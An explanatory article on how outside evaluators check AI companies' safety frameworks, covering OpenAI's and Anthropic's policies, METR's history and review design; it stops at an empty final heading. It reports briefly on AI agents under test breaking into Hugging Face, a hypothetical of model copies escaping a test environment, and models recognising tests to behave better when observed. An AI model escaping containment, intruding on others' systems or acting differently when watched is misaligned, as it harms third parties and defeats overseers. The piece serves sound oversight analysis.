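# How outside evaluators check AI companies' scaling commitments

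## What are scaling commitments, and who checks them?

The companies that build the most capable AI models have published policies on how they will handle models more dangerous than their current ones. Many of these policies contain scaling commitments, which are promises to make further training, internal use or release of stronger models depend on stated safety and security conditions. Scaling here means any growth in what an AI system can do, whether from a bigger training run or from better tools and prompting. A company's safety framework is the published policy that contains its scaling commitments. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Ten other companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews their developers'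 claims about risk.

A company can publish a framework without promising much in it. METR found conditions for halting a model's release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere's framework had neither. All twelve included some intention to set up oversight of how the company carries out its policy.

### How a commitment works

A typical commitment has the form "if the model can do X, then we must have Y". For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says, roughly, that if a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, OpenAI must have strong security around the model and, before releasing it outside the company, strong safeguards against misuse.

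The "if" half is a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers further safeguards or a new decision. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and counts help only if it goes beyond what that person could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because a company that compared each new model with the previous one could find each time that the new model added only a little.

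The "then" half lists safeguards, the measures that make harm less likely once the ability exists. Some guard against misuse, such as someone talking the model into helping with a weapon. These can include monitoring use, restricting access or training the model to refuse. Others guard against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief could run a copy with those restrictions removed. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a developer that cannot prevent misuse should not deploy the model, even to its own staff, and a developer that cannot prevent theft should secure the weights as best it can and stop building further models with the same ability until its security improves.

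OpenAI calls the novice threshold "High". The threshold above it is "Critical", which a model reaches if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological agent without human intervention. OpenAI promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. So one framework can restrict release at one level of ability and training at another.

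OpenAI makes every decision in this process internally. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. The company also runs the tests that show whether a model has reached a threshold. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model to show its full ability, so a model may have reached a threshold even if a weak test doesn't show it.

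On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level in any category. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Anyone checking OpenAI's commitment would want to know when the company first had reason to think Astra had met the threshold, whether it had specified its Critical safeguards by then, and, if not, whether it paused development.

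They would also want to know which version of the commitments applied. Two weeks before that announcement, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. Some of the changes were small clarifications, but version 3.0 was a complete rewrite. It is harder to hold a company to a commitment that it can revise at will.

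### Following the policy and having a good one

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of review that an outsider can do. A compliance review checks whether a company does what its framework says, while an adequacy review checks whether following the framework would keep risk acceptably low.

A compliance review can turn up quite mundane problems. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and listed where it had not met the letter of it, in an account that is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and counting the best one, or prompting it to reason step by step. In one area the tests were not explicitly designed to provide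 the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. That may well be right, though the missing elicitation is more serious than the delay because it affects whether the results meant anything. Anthropic conducted this review itself, an arrangement that a third-party review would replace.

A company can also pass a compliance review with an inadequate policy. For example, OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity covers models that remove the bottlenecks in large-scale hacking. One of the safeguards at that level is protection against misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The requirement applies once the company puts the model to large-scale internal use, but does not cover test runs. Suppose a company had only this rule on misalignment, and its engineers gave a few copies of a new model a hacking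 exercise without any such protection. If the copies got out of the test environment and into somebody else's computers, a compliance reviewer would find no breach, because the company had done everything it promised. An adequacy reviewer should have noticed this gap in the policy beforehand.

The company is imaginary, but a real incident illustrates the hazard. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's president gave the US Senate written testimony on the incident that September, which is listed in METR's *Updates*. The incident alone does not establish whether OpenAI was following its own framework at the time.

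Well before then, outside critics had questioned whether that framework was adequate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses concern that OpenAI had set its thresholds badly, especially the cyber threshold, because cybersecurity was the only category in which crossing a threshold triggered safeguards against misalignment. It also notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to handle Critical capabilities.

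Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the measures the company plans to take whatever its competitors do, alongside the stronger measures it believes the whole industry would need to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic will not commit to the stronger measures on its own, so it could carry out all its plans and still fall short of what it considers safe for the industry. The policy also provides for a third-party review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

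Two other documents address the larger question of how dangerous the models are. A risk report is a company's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months. An external review is an outsider's published assessment of such a report. It covers whether the report contains enough information, whether the reasoning holds up, and where the reviewer disagrees. It comes closer to an adequacy review than the yearly procedural check does, because a reviewer can conclude that a company followed every step and still misjudged the risk.

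### Who the evaluators are

A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation, not controlled by the AI company, that tests the company's models or examines its safety and security practices. Organisations that do this work, or might do it, have very different skills.

Research groups such as METR study models and the arguments companies make about them. In 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release, and reviewed parts of two Anthropic risk reports. METR staff also spent three weeks at a time attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, to see what those systems would miss. Some groups now place embedded evaluators inside companies, with access to some of their internal systems, documents and staff. Homewood and colleagues call METR and Apollo Research "evaluation firms" because of the work they do, though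 METR is a nonprofit.

Security testers have a longer history outside AI. Firms such as NCC Group and Mandiant examine whether an intruder could get into a company's systems. The better tests are adversarial, meaning that the tester looks for unexpected weaknesses and combines several small ones instead of only confirming that the documented controls exist. An outsider would use this kind of test to find out whether a company protects its model weights as its scaling commitment promises.

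General consultancies, such as Accenture, and the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) specialise in checking whether an organisation follows its own procedures. Homewood and colleagues proposed them as possible reviewers of safety frameworks, along with law firms and specialist AI audit firms. In the cheapest version they describe, a Big Four firm works alone from material such as public documents and organisation charts. In a more ambitious version, it joins an evaluation firm, interviews staff and reads internal reports. Anthropic's lapses in 2024 support the case for the joint version. An accountant could have found that the tests ran three days late, but it takes experience in testing models to notice that the testers had skipped a technique that might have changed the answer.

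Governments also evaluate models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Their testing resembles that of private groups, but governments can also set minimum standards for auditors, license them and punish negligent ones. They can also handle secrets that private groups cannot. OpenAI's framework, for example, has the company consult US government bodies about nuclear risks, partly because the information is classified. Brundage and colleagues nonetheless want private organisations to do most of the auditing, under public supervision. They doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they would rather not concentrate all oversight of AI in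 one institution. Some of the paper's authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which would be natural candidates for the job.

The same paper defines three terms that people in the field use loosely. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power a training run used. Evaluation means measuring or analysing a model or the organisation that runs it. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party, which can then assure others that a company's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. Because some audits are much more thorough than others, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit of an AI company can support. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest, the auditor can rule out significant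 deception by the company. They considered the upper two levels not yet achievable, and counted METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models among the first audits to reach level one.

By a definition that requires deep access to non-public information, proper auditing of leading AI companies did not yet exist in December 2025. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

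The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a US charity that promotes auditing and helps develop standards for it. Miles Brundage, who co-founded it after working at OpenAI, describes it as a think tank. "We're not trying to be the auditors exactly," he writes in *The Launch of AVERI*. AVERI plans a few pilot audits to show how one might work, and its staff helped write the first standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. Brundage regards that standard as an early "bronze" one, with a more demanding and detailed "gold" standard still to come.

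### From ARC Evals to METR

Outside evaluators were testing AI models before companies made scaling commitments. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team was called ARC Evals. The team studied whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles, abilities that might make a system hard to shut down.

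Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy took effect on 19 September 2023, and Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired it. A week later ARC Evals published its own account of what such a policy should contain. It said the developer should state which dangerous abilities would make it unsafe to continue, what protections it needs against them, how it will test for early warning signs, and whether it is prepared to pause if its protections don't keep up with those abilities. ARC Evals also included accountability, meaning that outsiders should be able to verify that the developer is keeping its commitments and to criticise the policy itself.

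ARC Evals hoped that the scheme would appeal to people who disagreed about the danger. If the tests were accurate enough, development would stop only where dangerous abilities appeared, so a pessimist and a sceptic could accept the same rule. The argument depends on that accuracy, and the team admitted that the science of such tests was very new. It also allowed that a developer might in some cases keep scaling if it thought its rivals' progress too dangerous and had exhausted other remedies, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that it was no longer scaling safely. The team did not expect voluntary promises to be enough, and it edited the text a month later, after readers worried that people would take the policies for a substitute for regulation.

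In December 2023 ARC Evals became METR, a standalone nonprofit. By then many people thought it was the auditor of the leading AI companies, and in 2024 METR corrected this. "We should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude," it wrote, calling that work informal pilots or research collaborations. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to share its findings outside the companies. Nobody had formally expected its results to affect release decisions, and it had lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs. OpenAI had acknowledged the limited access in its own published account of GPT-4. ARC could not give the model extra training for particular tasks, and it never saw the final version, which was better at solving problems and could take in longer texts. Reliably judging the released model's risky abilities would have required both the extra training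 and access to the final version.

At the time, METR said its priority was the science of evaluation, and it hoped governments, companies or other outsiders would use its methods. It said it was also interested in doing third-party evaluations itself, but that this depended partly on whether companies would grant the access and whether governments would require it. Some of the terms it lacked in 2023 now exist in writing. Under Anthropic's current policy, an external reviewer publishes a written report and may criticise the company's conduct, so long as it reveals no confidential information. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision on whether to go ahead with a model.

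## Why involve outsiders in a company's own safety policy?

An AI company with a safety framework writes its own rules, tests its own model, judges the results and profits if the model goes ahead. Anyone in that position would be tempted to interpret a borderline result in their own favor, and the sums are large. In August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year, more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Amodei himself acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that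 commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, which makes AI's risks more acute.

A company's oversight of its own safety policy can fail even if nobody acts in bad faith. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. They add that people in close-knit teams tend to keep their doubts to themselves. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning, because Boeing certified too much of its own work and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns.

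A company left to itself will sometimes hold back, even at its own expense. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and in mid-August some of its largest training runs were still on hold, as Kahn reports. But OpenAI chose which parts to pause and when to restart them, and the public had no way to tell whether two weeks was long enough.

### What outsiders cannot see

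The people who carry out a safety framework know far more about it than anyone else, including most of their colleagues. For example, the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI also said that its own campaigns with external testers had confirmed the fix, with the final version blocking every serious, verified method of getting hacking help from the model. The Institute could not properly test that final version. OpenAI may well have been right, but the public had to rely on its word, even though outsiders had taken part at two stages.

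Timing is just as hard to check from outside. Two weeks before OpenAI announced that Astra had met its Critical threshold, Kahn reported that the company already considered the model's cybersecurity risks "critical" under its framework. An outsider can date the report and the announcement, but only someone with access to internal records could find the first test result that suggested the risks were critical.

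Brundage and colleagues think companies should publish more, but that this would not be enough. Some details ought to stay secret, such as exactly how a criminal might use a model to make a weapon, and many others mean little to readers who have never run safety tests. An outside evaluator who can read the confidential material and publish a conclusion avoids both problems, provided people have reason to trust the evaluator.

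### Rivals, boards and staff

Homewood and colleagues list three benefits for a company of an outside compliance review. Its employees probably follow the safety framework more closely, outsiders have better reason to believe that they do, and the board, senior managers and other staff have better reason to believe it too. The evidence for the first benefit comes from ordinary workplaces, where employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit. The same effect is plausible at AI companies, but nobody has shown it there.

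Rival companies are among the outsiders who want this assurance. The frameworks of Meta and OpenAI define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have released, so a company's belief about its rivals can change what its own rules allow. Amodei wants every leading company to admit embedded evaluators, which he regards as the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* also quotes him as expecting rivals to agree on common standards more easily if such evaluators are in place.

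Whether outside checks work depends on what each company wants. Suppose two companies would each rather hold back a dangerous model if the other does too, and go ahead only for fear of falling behind. A trustworthy report that the rival is keeping its promise removes the reason to rush. But if one company would go ahead whatever its rival did, the report makes no difference, and only a penalty would stop it. A report that the rival has broken its promise could even speed both of them up.

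There is little evidence that companies are in the first situation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in it. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, and it concerns practices that help with hiring. Holding back a finished model is a much bigger sacrifice. In the same essay, Amodei proposes requiring audits and embedded evaluators by law, which would cover companies that don't want them. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, objects that China will not adopt the same constraints. He was arguing against a regulator, but his objection also applies to outside evaluation, because Anthropic can't learn anything about a laboratory in Beijing from a review of OpenAI.

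A company's board usually hears about safety from the managers whose work it is supposed to oversee, so an outside report gives it a second source. In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with the White House recommending that an independent board committee oversee both the safety teams and the outside audits, according to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Homewood and colleagues suggest that staff on other projects could read a lightly redacted version of the outside report under a confidentiality agreement.

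Staff sometimes tell an outside reviewer what they have not told their managers. But they may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement or stand to gain from the launch. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their phones for messages to third parties, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this account. If Balesni is right, an evaluator who interviewed OpenAI's staff that month would have learned less than one would expect from the number of interviews. Anonymous surveys, private interviews and a written statement of what staff may disclose would help staff speak more openly.

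### Why evaluators should see the draft

A reviewer who is brought in after a policy is final has to work with its wording. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for instance, said that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on a model. The company complies with that sentence whether it asks anyone or not. Homewood and colleagues would replace it with a specific condition under which the company must consult experts. They would also have reviewers list every commitment too vague to check, and that list would be more useful before the company adopted the policy.

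Outsiders also need to review the tests early. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of leading AI developers, notes that outside reviews of test methods are most valuable while the designs can still change. A test of knowledge about dangerous germs, for example, may only measure whether a model knows general microbiology. If a reviewer notices this a week before launch, the company has no time to replace the worthless result.

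Another reason to involve outsiders early is to ensure that the company keeps what they need to repeat a test: a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring guide. A company that never promised to keep these may no longer have them a year later. People can also agree on a limit much more easily before anyone knows the model's score. Once a model has scored 62, deciding whether the limit should be 60 or 65 also means deciding whether to launch.

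### Making one threshold checkable

The Frontier Model Forum gives "substantially assisting with CBRN weapons development" as an example of the severe harms that thresholds concern. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Two honest reviewers could read the same test results and disagree about whether a model assists "substantially". The phrase also leaves open when to test, what to keep and who decides. The following illustration, with invented numbers, shows how a policy might word the biological part instead.

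> Before releasing a model outside the company, we will run a trial with 200 people who have a basic technical background. Half will use the model with its safeguards switched off, and half will use the internet without AI tools. Everyone will attempt the same planning exercise, which outside biologists have designed as a harmless stand-in for the hardest steps in making a known biological agent. We may treat the model as below the threshold only if the trial rules out, with 95% confidence, a rise of 20 percentage points or more in the share of people who succeed. For three years we will keep the exact version of the model, the instructions, every transcript, the scoring guide we fixed in advance, and our reasons for excluding anyone from the results. The evaluator will have the records and access to that version of the model at least 20 working days before the planned release. We will repeat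 the trial every six months while the model is in use. The evaluator decides whether the model is above or below the threshold, and our chief executive then decides what to do within the safeguards this policy requires. If the trial or the records are incomplete on the due date, the model counts as above the threshold.

The words "rules out" mean that a weak test counts against the company. Suppose that 30% of people succeed without the model and 35% succeed with it. With 100 people in each group, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points, so the true rise could be as high as 18 points, which is low enough for the model to pass. With only 25 people in each group, the margin is about 26 points, so the true rise could be as high as 31 points and the model fails, even though the observed result is the same. If the rule instead required proof of danger, the company could pass by running a trial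 too small to find anything.

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days. In practice, evaluators get less time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed on five working days with Astra and got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

This clause has its own weaknesses. A trial with 200 people is slow and expensive for a company that releases models every few weeks, so a real policy might use a cheap automated test first and save the trial for models that do well on it. The trial also tests planning on paper, which is easier than working in a laboratory. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* criticises companies for testing narrow tasks and then making claims about broad abilities, and a company that passed this trial and announced that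 its model "cannot help with bioweapons" would be doing the same. Somebody also has to defend the choice of 20 points. An outsider can check whether the model stayed below that threshold, but it takes an adequacy review to judge whether the threshold is right.

### How much a clean report tells you

Even with a checkable rule, an evaluator can miss a breach or fail to report one. A simple calculation, again with assumed numbers, gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company has breached its commitment. Suppose also that the evaluator detects a breach with probability *d*, reports a detected breach with probability *p*, and never raises a false alarm.

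Imagine 1,000 such cases. In 200 of them there is a breach, and in 800 there is none. If *d* and *p* are both 0.9, the evaluator detects 180 of the breaches and reports 162. The other 38 get a clean report, as do the 800 companies that did nothing wrong. So 38 of the 838 clean reports are misleading, which is about 4.5%. In general, the chance of a breach after a clean report is

0.2(1 − *dp*) / (0.2(1 − *dp*) + 0.8).

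| Chance of detecting a breach (*d*) | Chance of reporting it (*p*) | Chance of a breach after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 20% |

Access mostly affects *d*, because an evaluator with four days and no internal records will miss things. Independence mostly affects *p*, because an evaluator who fears losing the company's goodwill may soften a finding or leave it out. That fear can also lower *d* if it makes the evaluator search less hard, and a company with the right to redact findings can lower *p* even if the evaluator is willing to publish everything.

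Only the product of the chances of detection and reporting matters, so it helps more to improve the lower one. If the chance of detection is 0.9 and the chance of reporting is 0.5, perfect detection would lower the remaining chance of a breach from 12% to 11%, while raising the chance of reporting to 0.6 would lower it to about 10%. A company that offers wider access but keeps control over publication may therefore be improving detection when better reporting would reduce the risk more.

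The result also depends on how likely a breach was before the review. If the chance was 50%, a clean report from the best evaluator in the table would still leave it at 16%. A clean report from an evaluator with 0.5 for both detection and reporting would leave the same 16% for a company that started at 20%. Reviews can also lower the starting chance if staff follow the rules more closely because they know someone will check.

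### Objections

An evaluator who helped to write a policy may be reluctant to find fault with it, which is a good reason to have one organisation comment on the draft and another carry out the later review. Homewood and colleagues give similar advice about reviewers who sell the company other services. It also helps if the first organisation publishes its comments and leaves the writing to the company. Specialists are scarce, though, so complete separation may not be possible. METR's predecessor originated the idea behind Anthropic's policy, and METR now reviews Anthropic's risk reports. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) was broadly favourable, but METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive its tests for misalignment were. The model might have behaved better because it recognised a test, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed.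 This criticism is only partly reassuring, because it is easier to criticise the evidence in a report than to disown a policy one helped to design.

A clean review can also create false confidence. The public has long believed that a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, which is more than auditors promise, and Enron and Wirecard both collapsed despite having auditors. In the example above, if an evaluator has a 0.5 chance of detecting a breach and a 0.5 chance of reporting one it detects, a clean report lowers the probability of a breach only from 20% to 16%. If a government cancelled its own inspection because of that report, the public could end up worse off than with no review. An evaluator can reduce this danger by publishing what it could not check alongside what it found.

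*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a more radical criticism from the safety side. It argues that companies should have to prove their work safe, but that evaluators let development continue until somebody demonstrates a danger, and help with the companies' public relations in the meantime. Some readers replied that a law requiring tests is easier to enact once competent testers exist. The essay is right about many current arrangements, but the burden of proof depends on how a company or legislature writes the rule. Under the illustrative clause above, a missing or inconclusive test counts against the company.

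Reviews also create a security risk, because each outsider with access could leak information. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Banks accept the same risk and control it with supervised reading rooms and logs of every file a reviewer opens. Sacks also warns of long queues of models waiting for approval, which would be a serious problem under a licensing agency. Even a voluntary review can delay a launch by weeks if the company waits for the result. A company that can't wait that long can bring the evaluator in sooner.

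Outside evaluators can check whether a company slowed its models down when its safety policy required it. Some in the White House doubt that outsiders have much to add. One official told Curi (2026), for *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that the companies have the most expertise and are free to slow their own models down. Both points are true, but a company that is free to slow down may not do so when its policy requires it, and its expertise is a reason to give evaluators access to its staff.

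Sacks goes further, dismissing outside assessments as "pseudoscience", Eastland reports. People in the field acknowledge many of the problems that may have prompted the remark. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers do not yet know how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively and that tests of more autonomous systems are even less accurate. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, warned that models are becoming so good at recognising when they are being observed that testers are losing the ability to learn how they behave when unobserved. But Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, considers the results of outside assessments among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models.

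If the tests are as bad as Sacks suggests, the companies' own results are no better, because they use much the same methods, so a company could not rely on those results to show that a model was below a threshold. Much of an evaluator's work doesn't depend on the science of testing models, such as checking whether a company ran its test before the launch, kept the transcripts and told its board about a bad result.

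## What do company policies and laws require?

California's law on advanced AI requires large developers to disclose publicly how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but it doesn't require them to use any. The European Union's code of practice calls for an outside evaluation, with exceptions. An accord that six companies signed with the White House calls for an outside audit but has no legal force. Anthropic's own policy specifies a narrow condition that triggers outside review, while its rivals have mostly left the decision to their own judgement.

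### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) included a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. This commitment was in force until February 2026 and applied regardless of what other companies did.

Version 3.0 replaced it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, explains why. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

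Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both of which depend on its competitors. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. The actual situation is likely to fall between these cases, with several companies close together and at least one of them careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that situation, though it says it would strongly consider pausing. It also admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either case applies. An outside evaluator who examines only Anthropic would have the same difficulty.

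Anthropic replaced the old promise with risk reports, a move towards outside review, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals for improving its safeguards. The company grades its own progress on the roadmap and does not treat the goals as hard commitments. The requirements for risk reports are stricter. Anthropic must acknowledge in them when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models pose as much. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on what rivals are doing anyway, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as well as from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The trust is a body separate from management that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

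Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, led the rewrite after joining Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a post giving his own views, not the company's, he writes that a voluntary pause was never a main goal. He wanted policies that would push companies to build safeguards quickly and give regulators something to copy. He also hoped they would lead to some agreement about which risks were real.

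By that standard, Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked when its targets were achievable. It got many departments at Anthropic to cooperate on making models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. He thought the results on security were mixed, because the work concentrated on a few prominent measures and may have displaced less exciting improvements. The next level of safeguards would have required protecting model weights from state-backed attackers, possibly within two years, and he saw no plausible way to do that without pausing or something close to it. Staff could either try measures that were unlikely to succeed or make small improvements and hope that the requirement never took effect.

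His most persuasive argument is that a company that pauses alone may be unable to show others why it needed to. Anthropic adopted stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. With so little evidence to show others, a company that paused alone might seem to be raising a false alarm.

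Critics object mainly that Anthropic broke a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance. But he argues that people had relied on the old commitments, and that breaking them makes future agreements harder between companies and with governments. A reader commented on Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had explicitly called the policy a commitment and told the reader to hold the company to it. Karnofsky answers that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, though he accepts that the company is responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment.

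If pausing alone would have done little good, it was sensible to stop promising to do it, but anyone who relied on that promise still has a fair complaint.

The rewrite also changes an outside evaluator's job. Under the old policy, a reviewer could ask whether the required safeguards were in place before Anthropic went ahead. Now much depends on whether Anthropic has made a "strong argument" for safety, which reasonable people will disagree about. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, welcomes the roadmap and risk reports as a gain in openness but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI would rather a company be honest about its constraints than keep commitments it won't follow. It also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

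### When Anthropic must get an external review

Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and its public version is "significantly redacted" (both terms are defined).

A model is highly capable under Anthropic's policy if the company concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic would consider that threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also do so if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because AI had automated research, and seemed likely to accelerate further. A report is significantly redacted if someone who read only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each decide that a report is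 significantly redacted. Outsiders cannot, but Anthropic shows the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version leaves out too much.

The Trust can also require Anthropic to arrange a review of any risk report, or of any section of one. It gained this power in April 2026, along with the power to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Reviews the Trust requests may be private.

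It is unclear whether the condition for automatic external review has been met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a 10 November filing in which Anthropic told investors that it had met the automated-research threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. In a document dated one day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. These statements are compatible, because the threshold can apply to the pace of progress across models as well as to the ability of one model. But the rule on external review applies to a report that covers a *model* past the threshold, so on a strict reading, Anthropic could say that it has met the threshold without yet having a model that triggers the review.

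That reading would defeat the purpose of the rule, and other parts of the policy count against it. Anthropic writes that it intends the threshold to reflect its definition of a highly capable model. Its summary of what it will do at the threshold includes publishing risk reports subject to review by at least one disinterested outsider, without the condition about redactions. But the summary adds no commitments of its own, according to a footnote, so it doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic published its last risk report in August, so the next one is due by February 2027. Anthropic should say before then whether it considers the review compulsory.

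Anthropic has already used outside reviewers before it was required to. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out five days before the November filing, and Anthropic had not yet declared the threshold met. METR read a private version of the August report but reviewed only one section of the public one. In the full process, each section must go to at least one reviewer, although Anthropic may divide the sections among several.

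Even when a review is compulsory, reviewers comment on a decision that management has already made. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk report, then send it to the board and the Trust. Reviewers receive it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the review before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may require this later.

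Risk reports also follow the calendar instead of the release schedule. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes its own analysis of that model's risks, but the rule on external review does not mention these analyses. If it published a risk report in February and released a much stronger model in March, the next report might not appear until August and the reviewer's comments until September, after the public had been using the model for half a year.

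Anthropic can change all of these rules by itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Because the Trust is only consulted, it cannot block a change to the rule that requires reviewers, though it can block a reviewer it dislikes. Anthropic must publish each new version of the policy by the day it takes effect and list what has changed.

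A change to the threshold can matter as much as a change to the review rule. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slowed it down enough to keep the overall pace level. There is a reasonable argument for this decision, since Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway acceleration. But it also removes one situation in which somebody might have demanded an external review.

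### What the other companies promise

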